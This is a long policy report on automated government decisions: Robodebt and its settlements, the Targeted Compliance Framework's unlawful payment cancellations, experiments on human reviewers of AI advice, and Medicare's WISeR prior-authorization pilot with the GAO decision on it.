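A new government set up the royal commission in August 2022, and Commissioner Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. She had powers that the Ombudsman had lacked or not used. According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission issued 180 notices to produce documents, received more than 958,000 documents in response, and heard from 115 witnesses.

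Holmes found that removing people from the process was "a key factor in the harm it did". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a single legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. Holmes also wanted to strengthen the Ombudsman. Government papers released through Right to Know, a freedom-of-information website, list a legal duty for public servants to use their best endeavors to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and a further power to obtain information.

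The commission's documents also changed what the victims received. A class action on behalf of some 648,000 people had ended in 2021 with a payment of about $112 million, separate from the refunds the government was already making. The $1.2 billion reported in headlines at the time included refunds and cancelled debts. The judge who approved the settlement was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and said that one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation.

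The commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class applied to appeal against the old settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew they were acting unlawfully and would cause harm, or were recklessly indifferent to both. The government settled before the court decided that claim.

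The Federal Court approved the new settlement on June 23, 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million. Of the new amount, $475 million is for compensation, $60 million for running the payment scheme and $13.5 million for legal costs. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that about 125,000 people have registered. After the litigation funder takes $35 million, they will receive roughly $3,500 each on average.

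Under the settlement, people who repaid unlawful debts can take a fixed $1,750 without evidence. Those who never paid, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they repaid, can take $1,000 if they show the debt caused some loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 for a psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. The last payments are due by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

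### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia has used the Targeted Compliance Framework since July 2018 to penalize job seekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits, such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy. Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, pays and cancels the benefits. Outside companies and charities, known as providers, supervise most of the job seekers and can give them demerits.

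A job seeker with five demerits can enter the "penalty zone" after Services Australia has assessed whether she can meet her requirements. There, she loses one week's payment for a first failure and two weeks' payment for a second. After a third, her payment is cancelled, and she must wait four weeks and apply again.

Until April 2022, the law required the payment to be cancelled if an official found at that last step that the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the law's "must" to "may", and the official also had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response, for instance when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

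Parliament had given officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but nobody changed the software to let them use it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that when an official found no reasonable excuse for a failure and recorded it, the system cancelled the payment at once. Officials therefore decided whether a person had a reasonable excuse, but not whether the penalty should apply.

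The result was 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46% of those affected were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of the employment service's users.

DEWR explained that it had left the system alone because it believed the amendment merely brought the law into line with existing practice, a view supported by the official memorandum accompanying the bill. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important", but it raised no further concerns after DEWR assured it that nothing would change.

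Routine checks couldn't find the mistake either, because neither DEWR nor Services Australia tested the software's business rules against the amended statute. DEWR tested whether the software followed those rules, and Services Australia checked decisions on the assumption that automatic cancellation was lawful.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused these cancellations that July. It made no public announcement at the time and did not brief the Ombudsman until late November. The Ombudsman concluded that DEWR had left job seekers to bear the risk while it waited for certainty. Even after the head of DEWR had ordered a pause, the system automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different provision.

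The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the software for DEWR in 2025 and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound. The software's logic did not match the policy or the law, and years of changes had made it unstable. In one example from the Ombudsman's chronology, staff fixed two faults that had kept people in the penalty zone too long, but the repairs created a third fault that kept others there too long.

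### What has stopped and what has resumed

DEWR paused further penalties while the reviews continued. *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, an August 2026 statement by the department's head, Duggan, sets out the plan for resuming the penalties.

| Penalty | Paused | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures | July 2024 | Paused until early 2027 |
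| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | September 2024 | Resumed October 26, 2026 |
| Cancellation after losing a job through one's own conduct | March 2025 | Paused until early 2027 |
| Loss of one or two weeks' payment for persistent failures | March 2025 | Paused until early 2027 |

Suspensions for refusing work also resumed on October 26, while other suspensions had never stopped. The Ombudsman objected that suspensions in the penalty zone take effect automatically, before the person can explain, and recommended first allowing five days for an explanation.

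The cancellations for not reconnecting affected far more people than the 964. When DEWR suspends someone's payment, that person has four weeks to do what the notice requires or give a valid reason. Since December 2020 the software had been counting from the wrong date, which cut the period by two days. Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centers, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. The estimate doesn't show how many would have kept their payments with the full four weeks.

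DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a 'reconnection requirement' within 4 weeks* says that the system now uses the correct dates and that its notices explain what people must do and by when, and how to seek a review. Duggan argues that DEWR is responsible for administering the law Parliament enacted, and has promised human involvement in key decisions before the remaining penalties return.

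Five advocacy organisations on DEWR's reference group oppose the restart. They say in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026) that DEWR has not answered their questions about whether the framework is lawful, and that callers to its helpline routinely wait more than three hours. Such waits make the right to explain oneself within a deadline less useful.

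Compensation has also been slow. By December 1, 2025, DEWR and Services Australia had paid 604 of the 964 people a total of $872,964, or about $1,445 each on average. DEWR compensated people only if it judged that an official who had properly considered their circumstances would not have cancelled their payments. Others had to supply more information, in some cases about events three years earlier. The Ombudsman called this unfair because the agencies had made the error.

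In October 2026, DEWR began inviting people in the much larger group to claim. Unlike Michigan's automatic re-examination, this approach requires people to respond, although DEWR is using its own data to find those most likely to qualify.

### Can a computer make a decision?

Australian courts have considered whether a computer's output is legally a decision. The answer affects whether an agency is bound by what it sends out, and whether a person has anything to appeal.

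The leading case is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A taxpayer who owed tax and interest had been negotiating with the tax office. An official entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter stating that the office would accept a lump sum of about $839,000, including interest, as full payment. After the taxpayer paid it, the office said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

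He argued that the letter recorded a decision to waive the rest. The Full Federal Court rejected this, two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter looked like a decision, but no official had decided to waive the interest. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to adapt to how agencies now work, and that it would be unfair to let an agency disown such a letter.

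Kerr's concern is serious. On the majority's reasoning, the less thought an official gives to an automated letter, the more easily the agency may avoid being bound by it. The American judge in the humanities grants case took the opposite approach and held the government to the classifications ChatGPT had produced for it, though the legal question was different.

Parliament has avoided the problem in some areas by passing deeming provisions, which treat a computer's output as an official's decision. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act lets the department head arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law then treats as the head's own. The Migration Act has a similar rule for the immigration minister. These provisions give an affected person a decision to challenge and someone who must answer for it.

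A deeming provision determines who is legally treated as having made a decision, but it doesn't make up for missing evidence or judgment. A debt based on averaging would have been just as unsupported if the law had treated it as the department head's decision. Section 6A was in force throughout the period of the unlawful cancellations, and the Ombudsman still found them contrary to law. A program can apply a mandatory rule if its programmers have understood the rule, but it is less clear that a program can exercise a discretionary power, which requires the official to consider circumstances that nobody listed in advance. The Ombudsman notes that the courts have not settled whether a person must always exercise such a discretion, and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one.

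### The promised law

The royal commission criticized Parliament for amending one statute at a time, which it called "patching over problems", Information Age reported. It wanted one framework for all automated government services, with a clear route to review. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. It did not adopt the commission's closing recommendation to end the special secrecy of Cabinet documents, even though the misleading proposal behind Robodebt had itself been a Cabinet document.

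The Attorney-General's Department consulted on the framework for automated decisions from late 2024 into early 2025. The government had not settled it when the Ombudsman reported in August 2025, and it is unclear how far the drafting has progressed since. A narrower change takes effect on December 10, 2026, when the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 will require agencies and many companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make by computer. This will help people find out that a system exists, but it gives them no new way to contest its decisions.

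The promise of a general law has also delayed binding rules for employment services. When Parliament changed "must" to "may" in 2022, it ordered the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, which would set rules on fairness, transparency, privacy and accessibility in those services. DEWR drafted the rules, then postponed them after the royal commission so that they would be consistent with the wider reform. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued them and revised them later. DEWR did not consult the public on a draft until September 2026, and it was still considering the responses when the cancellations resumed.

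### Ombudsman, tribunal and royal commission compared

| Body | Speed | Access to evidence | Power over the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | About three months for Robodebt and six for the first report on the compliance framework | In 2017, relied on what departments chose to hand over | Recommendations only |
| Tribunal | Ruled against averaging by March 2017 | The papers in one person's case | Could cancel that person's debt |
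| Royal commission | Began almost three years after Robodebt ended and took 11 months | Compelled documents and witnesses on a huge scale | Recommendations only |

The tribunal reached the right answer 32 months before the government accepted it, and did so with the least evidence of the three. Its weakness was that an agency could lose repeatedly and carry on as before. A rule requiring agencies either to appeal such rulings or to apply them to everyone in the same position, including people who never appeal, would have forced a decision in 2017.

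The Ombudsman could examine the whole system quickly, but in 2017 the office avoided asking whether the automated debts were lawful, the one question that could have ended the scheme. It did much better in 2025, when it stated plainly that the payment cancellations were unlawful and told DEWR not to resume them until the errors were fixed. DEWR had already paused the cancellations by then, so the Ombudsman influenced the terms of the restart and compensation. DEWR accepted every recommendation in the first report of the 2025 investigation.

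A royal commission can obtain almost any evidence, but only a government can create one, and governments seldom do so to investigate their own schemes while those schemes are running. Holmes's inquiry came too late to prevent any Robodebts. Its warnings about automation also did not stop the unlawful cancellation of job seekers' payments. DEWR learned of the fault two months after the report and kept cancelling payments for another ten months. The inquiry's clearest practical effect was a second settlement, more than four times the size of the first, which resulted from documents it uncovered.

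## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct AI systems

After MiDAS, Michigan's legislature required a person to verify fraud findings, and Australia's employment department has promised to involve people in key decisions before it resumes its remaining penalties. Both remedies depend on reviewers noticing when an output is wrong. Agency records rarely show whether they do, because nobody has established which outputs were wrong. In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong and can compare people who see AI advice with people who work alone.

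### Early experiments and Green's objection

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. Much of the older research on it concerned aviation, medicine and the military. In experiments published in 2023, researchers in the Netherlands tested for it in public administration. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

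When the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers called this selective adherence. The pattern did not appear in a further experiment with civil servants, soon after a national scandal over discriminatory benefit checks. Dutch police officers who tried a mock crime-prediction system also trusted recommendations that matched their own intuition, according to *‘Just like I thought’*, and explanations of the system's reasoning had no effect on their trust. Reviewers like these might miss an error that fits what they already believe, even if they catch errors that look odd to them.

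In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require. Green also argued that the policies legitimize faulty systems, because an agency can point to the reviewer as its safeguard and the vendor can blame the reviewer for mistakes. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would, under Green's proposal, have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its form of human review works, and submit both for public approval.

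A reviewer who catches a few errors is better than none if the agency would have used the system anyway. But if legislators or a court allowed the system because they were promised human review, the fair comparison is with the old process, and people may be worse off under the system with a weak reviewer than they were before.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

US states are bringing AI into Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, and the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps them buy food. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot gives caseworkers wrong advice about SNAP.

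Researchers recruited 125 caseworkers, with four years' experience on average, from non-profit organizations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether a client may deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. The topics came from errors that auditors had found in real SNAP cases, and two experts confirmed each answer. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question, and the researchers set the number of wrong suggestions in advance, from none to 21.

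Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right, while those given chatbot suggestions averaged 70%. Even the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the score to 57%. But the caseworkers' accuracy on 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion showed that they were poor at spotting the chatbot's mistakes.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
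|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

When the suggestion was wrong, caseworkers still reached the right answer 19% of the time, which is in effect their catch rate. Without a suggestion, their colleagues got the same questions right twice as often. The damage was greatest on the easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer until a chatbot told them something else. (Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so those figures are less certain.)

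Caseworkers also turned down good advice. On these questions they gave a wrong answer 27% of the time even when the suggestion was right. If a chatbot is right with probability *a*, a caseworker who uses it will be right with probability

0.73*a* + 0.19(1 − *a*)

For a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, this comes to 65%. That is far better than the 38% the caseworker would manage alone, but worse than the chatbot's own 85%. Giving her the final say improves on the chatbot's answers only if *a* is below about 0.41. This calculation assumes that people follow good and bad chatbots equally readily, which is roughly what Gosciak and colleagues found. The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated (0.04) with its actual accuracy.

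These numbers probably understate what a well-equipped official could do. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, whereas a caseworker has a policy manual. Government eligibility workers also know SNAP better than non-profit staff, who cover a dozen or more programs. On the other hand, 37% of participants failed an attention check, and staff may be similarly inattentive at work. Staff may also stop consulting a tool. Use of the chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

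### Hiring and lending decisions

Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to see than a wrong answer to a SNAP question, because each decision may look reasonable and the bias appears only across many of them. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, studied this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They trained AI models on the results. Professionals then saw these people as applicants in 12 pairs and chose between the two in each pair. The professionals' pay depended on how well the applicants they chose had worked or how much those applicants had repaid. One group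 decided alone. A second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they had tended to prefer women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also shifted their choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

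Yet the professionals often didn't follow the AI. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. The AI's bias still affected their choices in this experiment, so frequent disagreement with a system may not mean that an agency's staff are exercising independent judgment.

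The sums at stake were a few euros, and nobody lost a job or a loan. The researchers also interviewed 13 participants, who said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

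### Where people and AI did better together

Several recent experiments have more encouraging results. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI assistance. In the first half of the trial, before anyone had seen a case twice, AI assistance multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 2.5. Across the whole trial, a pathologist did worse with AI in only 0.6% of observations, and in 0.2% the cause was clearly an AI error that the pathologist adopted.

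That 0.2% is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right, so it isn't the share of AI errors that the pathologists failed to catch. It does measure how often assistance did harm, which was rarely. The pathologists were specialists who could examine the tissue themselves, so they were much better placed to catch errors than a benefits official who sees a risk score and a summary.

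Recruiters also improved on an AI system's suggestions in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which scores shortlists for gender fairness (higher is fairer). The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699, and the candidates recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. The recruiters could then search for more candidates themselves, and this search produced the fairest results. An official who can only approve or reject a refusal cannot look beyond the AI's output in this way.

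Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 1,592 members of the public identified airplanes with AI advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so the gap can't be attributed to training alone.

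Results for physicians are mixed, and they matter for Medicare's pilot on prior approval, which relies on clinicians to review proposed refusals. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of cases correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. When physicians thought a source cited by the model supported its answer, they took correct advice 77% of the time, against 34% without such support. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, against 92% without it. Citations under wrong answers seem to have reassured physicians more often than they alerted them, although the physicians judged for themselves whether a source was supportive, so some may already have been persuaded.

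*AI Consilium* (2026), which summarizes earlier medical trials, describes one from 2026 in which physicians performed better with AI, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. However, physicians working with the AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone. Like the caseworkers, they benefited from the advice but did not become reliable at telling when it was wrong.

### Why reviewers miss errors

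Lack of time is the most obvious reason reviewers fail to correct AI systems. An official who signs 300 refusals in a four-hour afternoon has 48 seconds for each. Older research summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under heavy mental load.

Some officials now doubt that government has the resources for human review of AI systems. At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said cuts to staff and contract support had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and "then report back to us". Rojas would let them run unattended only with minimal privileges, on well-protected networks,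 under continuous monitoring and a strong risk-management framework. Rojas also called for national rules on AI.

Those conditions come from computer security and limit what an AI agent can reach on a network, so they would do little for someone whose benefits the agent had wrongly refused. Rojas was giving one official's view and did not say that the department was removing people from decisions about benefits. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favor of human review at the same event. But any agency that has lost staff faces the shortage Rojas described, and an agency that admits it has no reviewers is easier to oversee than one whose few reviewers approve everything.

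More time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the evidence. Michigan's software couldn't read some faxed documents, and an examiner who saw only what the software had recorded would have repeated its mistake. An explanation from the system is a poor substitute for the case file. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. A citation to the exact paragraph of a policy manual might therefore help, if the reviewer looks it up.

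Reviewers may also notice an error and leave it uncorrected, because disagreeing can mean writing a justification or missing a productivity target. This fits the European interviews, in which professionals didn't want to challenge their employers' guidelines. None of the experiments above varied the penalty for disagreeing, so it is hard to say how much the penalty matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. Sidney, the attorney who wants agencies to name who can halt a system, adds in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* that a reviewer may lack the institutional support needed to challenge the system.

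Loss of skill is difficult to study because it happens slowly. Green warned that people who hand a task to a machine get less of the practice they need to judge its work. At the median pace in the caseworker experiment, 45 questions take about half an hour, which is far too short for anyone to lose a skill. Spatola reports that, in experiments on AI assistance, people given direct answers came to rely on them more over time and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. That could reflect misplaced trust as much as lost skill, but either would weaken review after a system had been running for a while.

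Finally, a system that is usually right is hard to check because, as Aghion and Tirole argued, each inspection is unlikely to find anything. Suppose a system errs once in 100 cases. An official who reviews 40 cases a day will see about two errors and 198 correct outputs in a working week, so she gets used to agreeing. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A better system makes fewer errors, but reviewers may also catch a smaller share of them, so an agency can't assume that its old catch rate still holds after an upgrade.

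### What an outside auditor could measure

An inspector general or state auditor could start with the override rate, broken down by reviewer and by type of case. A low rate is ambiguous, as the invented example of 10,000 applications showed, and a higher one isn't necessarily better. The rate would also include decisions like those of the caseworkers who rejected the chatbot's correct suggestions and the professionals who ignored the AI's grades.

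The auditor therefore also needs the catch rate and the share of correct outputs that reviewers turn into errors. To measure these, someone has to decide a random sample of cases again, preferably without seeing the AI's output or the reviewer's decision. If the system is wrong in 8% of cases, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 80 errors, enough for a rough estimate of the catch rate. If it is wrong in 1%, the sample will contain only about ten, which is too few.

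Auditors can get around that shortage by planting wrong outputs in the normal workload and counting how many the reviewers correct. They use invented or closed cases so that no real person is wrongly refused. Gosciak and colleagues offer a model, because they compared performance on questions that language models had answered incorrectly. Crude errors would make reviewers look better than they are. If reviewers catch 19 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate probably lies between about 12% and 28%. That is precise enough to show that reviewers miss most errors, but not to detect a small improvement the following year. Repeating the test after several months would also show whether reviewers had become less vigilant, which Spatola wants agencies to check.

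Some decisions have no agreed correct answer, so an auditor cannot plant a clear error in them to test the reviewer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that European discrimination law relies more on context and judges' intuition than on a statistical formula, so two careful auditors may disagree about whether a reviewer should have stepped in. To test fairness, an auditor could compare outcomes across groups with and without the AI's advice, as the European researchers did.

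Time per case is easy to collect and can expose approvals made too quickly for anyone to have reviewed the file, such as a 12-page file approved in nine seconds. But it can't show that a review was good. Caseworkers spent a median of 37 seconds on a question with the chatbot and 38 without it, yet those who saw wrong suggestions missed most of the errors.

Appeals provide a check that doesn't depend on the agency's own staff. An auditor can calculate how often judges reverse refusals that a reviewer had approved, and check whether those reversals cluster around one reviewer, one rule or one version of the software. A high reversal rate is strong evidence that review is failing. But most people may never appeal, as in Michigan, so the auditor would also need to include unappealed refusals in the sample of cases decided afresh.

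## Medicare: AI companies that decide on prior approval for treatment

On January 1, 2026, six private companies began using AI to help decide whether Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, will pay for certain treatments. The pilot program, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays each company a share of what Medicare saves when the company refuses a treatment.

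Software can approve a request by itself, but a clinician has to review every refusal. WISeR therefore depends on the kind of human review that often failed in experiments, and the companies that supply the reviewers earn money from refusals.

### Why Medicare wanted prior approval

WISeR applies to Original Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service they provide, so they can earn more by providing more, whether or not patients need it. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), which invited companies to take part, cites an estimate that waste accounts for a quarter of US health spending. In a narrower estimate, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare put Original Medicare's 2022 spending on services of low value to patients at between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion.

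An unnecessary operation costs taxpayers money and can harm the patient if it goes wrong. CMS also cites a study estimating that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

Under prior authorization, a doctor asks whether the insurer will pay for a treatment before providing it. Private insurers use it widely, including those that run Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Original Medicare. Original Medicare had required it for only a short list of services, and the results encouraged CMS. Half-yearly spending on one group of outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, fell by almost a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays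 or deaths. But Medicare's regular contractors ran those programs and had no share in the savings, so the results may not carry over to WISeR.

CMS expected AI to make the process faster. A Massachusetts insurer had reported that an AI tool could process 88% of its requests for hip and knee procedures in real time. For WISeR's first year, CMS chose 13 services that it considered prone to waste or fraud, including epidural steroid injections, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. It looked for treatments that already had published coverage rules and were not for emergencies, when a delay would be more dangerous.

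### One injection, two routes

Suppose a woman in Ohio has chronic back pain and her doctor recommends an epidural steroid injection. Before 2026, the doctor would have given the injection and sent the bill to a Medicare Administrative Contractor, one of the private insurers that process and pay Original Medicare's claims. The contractor would probably have paid without looking at the patient's records. Less than 1% of claims received a manual review, according to a 2016 figure cited in GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programs for Congress and also issues legal decisions.)

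The doctor can now request approval before giving the injection. She sends the patient's records to Innovaccer, which WEDI, a health-technology industry group, lists as the company for Ohio. Innovaccer compares the records with Medicare's coverage rules and is supposed to reply within 72 hours. If it refuses, the doctor can resubmit the request as many times as she likes and ask to discuss the case with another clinician. She can also give the injection anyway and bill for it, but the contractor will then deny the claim.

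The doctor can also give the injection without requesting prior authorization. The contractor then flags her claim for pre-payment review and sends it to Innovaccer, which requests the records, reviews them and reports its decision. Doctors typically have 45 days to supply records, and it can take weeks or months to learn whether Medicare will pay. Prior authorization is optional in that she can choose this route, but Innovaccer judges the treatment either way.

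| Route | Company's decision | What the contractor does |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | Approves | Pays, if the later claim is correct and meets Medicare's rules |
| Prior authorization | Refuses | Denies the later claim |
| Pre-payment review | Approves | Pays |
| Pre-payment review | Refuses | Denies the claim |

The contractor still issues the formal approval or denial, but GAO found that it must follow the company's decision. The company therefore has effective authority over the claim.

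CMS left claims appeals with the contractors, so the contractor can review the case again if someone appeals. But a refused request for prior approval can't be appealed. An appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment, billed for it and received a denial. A doctor who expects a denial must tell the patient in writing, before treatment, that Medicare may not pay. A patient who can't risk the bill will probably go without the injection, leaving no claim to appeal. Many people in Michigan lost their appeal rights because they never saw the letter, but a Medicare patient who reads and understands the notice may still be unable to appeal because she can't afford to risk the bill.

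### What a refusal is worth

Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, so they gain nothing by saying no. CMS pays the WISeR companies for each refusal that stands, roughly according to this formula:

payment = *s* × (1 − *d*) × *P*

*P* is the average amount Medicare paid in the region over the previous 12 months for claims that included the treatment, including any extras billed with it. The contractor would have refused some of these claims anyway, so CMS subtracts *d*, the share contractors used to deny as medically unnecessary. *s* is the company's percentage of the remaining savings.

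If *P* is $10,000, *d* is 3% and *s* is 10%, the company receives $970. The 3% comes from CMS's illustration, and the other two figures are invented. The company receives nothing for an approval. It also receives nothing when a doctor decides not to request a treatment, even though Medicare saves the same amount.

CMS included several protections against needless refusals. A company receives only one payment no matter how many times it refuses the same treatment for the same patient and provider within 120 days. It loses that payment if it approves a resubmitted request, or if the doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal.

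All of these depend on somebody contesting the refusal. Suppose the company wrongly refuses 100 people whose doctors don't resubmit. If 5% appeal and 80% of those win, as in the invented agency described earlier, the company loses four payments and keeps 96, worth $93,120. Under the formula, the company earns as much from a wrong refusal that nobody contests as from a correct one.

CMS also adjusts payments each year for quality, based on processing times, appeal results, surveys of doctors and patients, and audits of whether decisions followed Medicare's rules. It called this adjustment critical to limiting bad incentives. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reports, citing program records it obtained, that a low score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%. A company that lost 10% could make up the money by increasing the refusals it is paid for by about 11%.

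CMS has stronger penalties, since it can withhold payments altogether or remove a company from the program. The program also has two three-year agreement periods, so a company that wants a second agreement has a reason to keep CMS satisfied.

The clinician requirement also discourages refusals, because it makes them more expensive for a company than automatic approvals. How well it protects patients depends on what the clinicians do. According to a CMS press release quoted by GAO, licensed clinicians make the final decision on each refusal, but the request for applications requires them to "review" it, which could mean little more than signing what the software drafted. CMS's list of possible data for companies to report includes refusals, resubmissions and reversals, but not how often clinicians overrule the software. CMS's audits could help fill that gap if they include a fresh decision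 on a sample of refusals.

### Should CMS have told Congress first?

In December 2025 four Democratic senators asked GAO whether the Congressional Review Act required CMS to submit WISeR to Congress before starting it. The 1996 law requires federal agencies to report each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. The report must contain a copy of the rule, a short explanation and the date the rule is due to take effect. For 60 days after that, Congress can use special procedures to disapprove the rule. If a resolution of disapproval becomes law, the rule has no effect.

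On July 1, 2025, CMS announced WISeR in a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, without sending this report. On May 12, 2026, GAO concluded in decision B-337994 that the notice was a rule and that CMS should have submitted it.

The Act borrows its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how US agencies make decisions. A rule must be:

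- a statement by an agency
- about the future
- that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, or describes the agency's organization, procedures or practices

The WISeR notice met all three requirements. The head of CMS had approved it, and it described a program that would begin six months later. It also required providers in six states to go through a new review, assigned that review to companies using AI, and set up a new way of paying them.

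The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CMS, replied that the notice was guidance and that the Act doesn't apply to guidance. GAO had rejected the same argument in 2012, when HHS used a memorandum to tell states how they could get waivers from federal welfare rules. Guidance can implement or interpret policy, so it can meet the definition even if an agency calls it non-binding.

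HHS also said it had informally notified some members' offices and committees. GAO replied, as it had in earlier cases, that informal notice does not satisfy the Act, which requires a specific report to both chambers and the Comptroller General. Informal notice would also let an agency choose which members of Congress to tell.

The Act has three exceptions. One covers rules addressed to particular people or organizations, and GAO found that it didn't apply because WISeR covers every provider of the selected services in the six states. Another covers an agency's internal management and staff, which WISeR doesn't concern. The third exempts rules about an agency's procedures that don't substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. It was harder to dismiss because WISeR does mainly change a procedure. HHS argued that it had left Medicare's coverage rules alone and that its models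 were voluntary.

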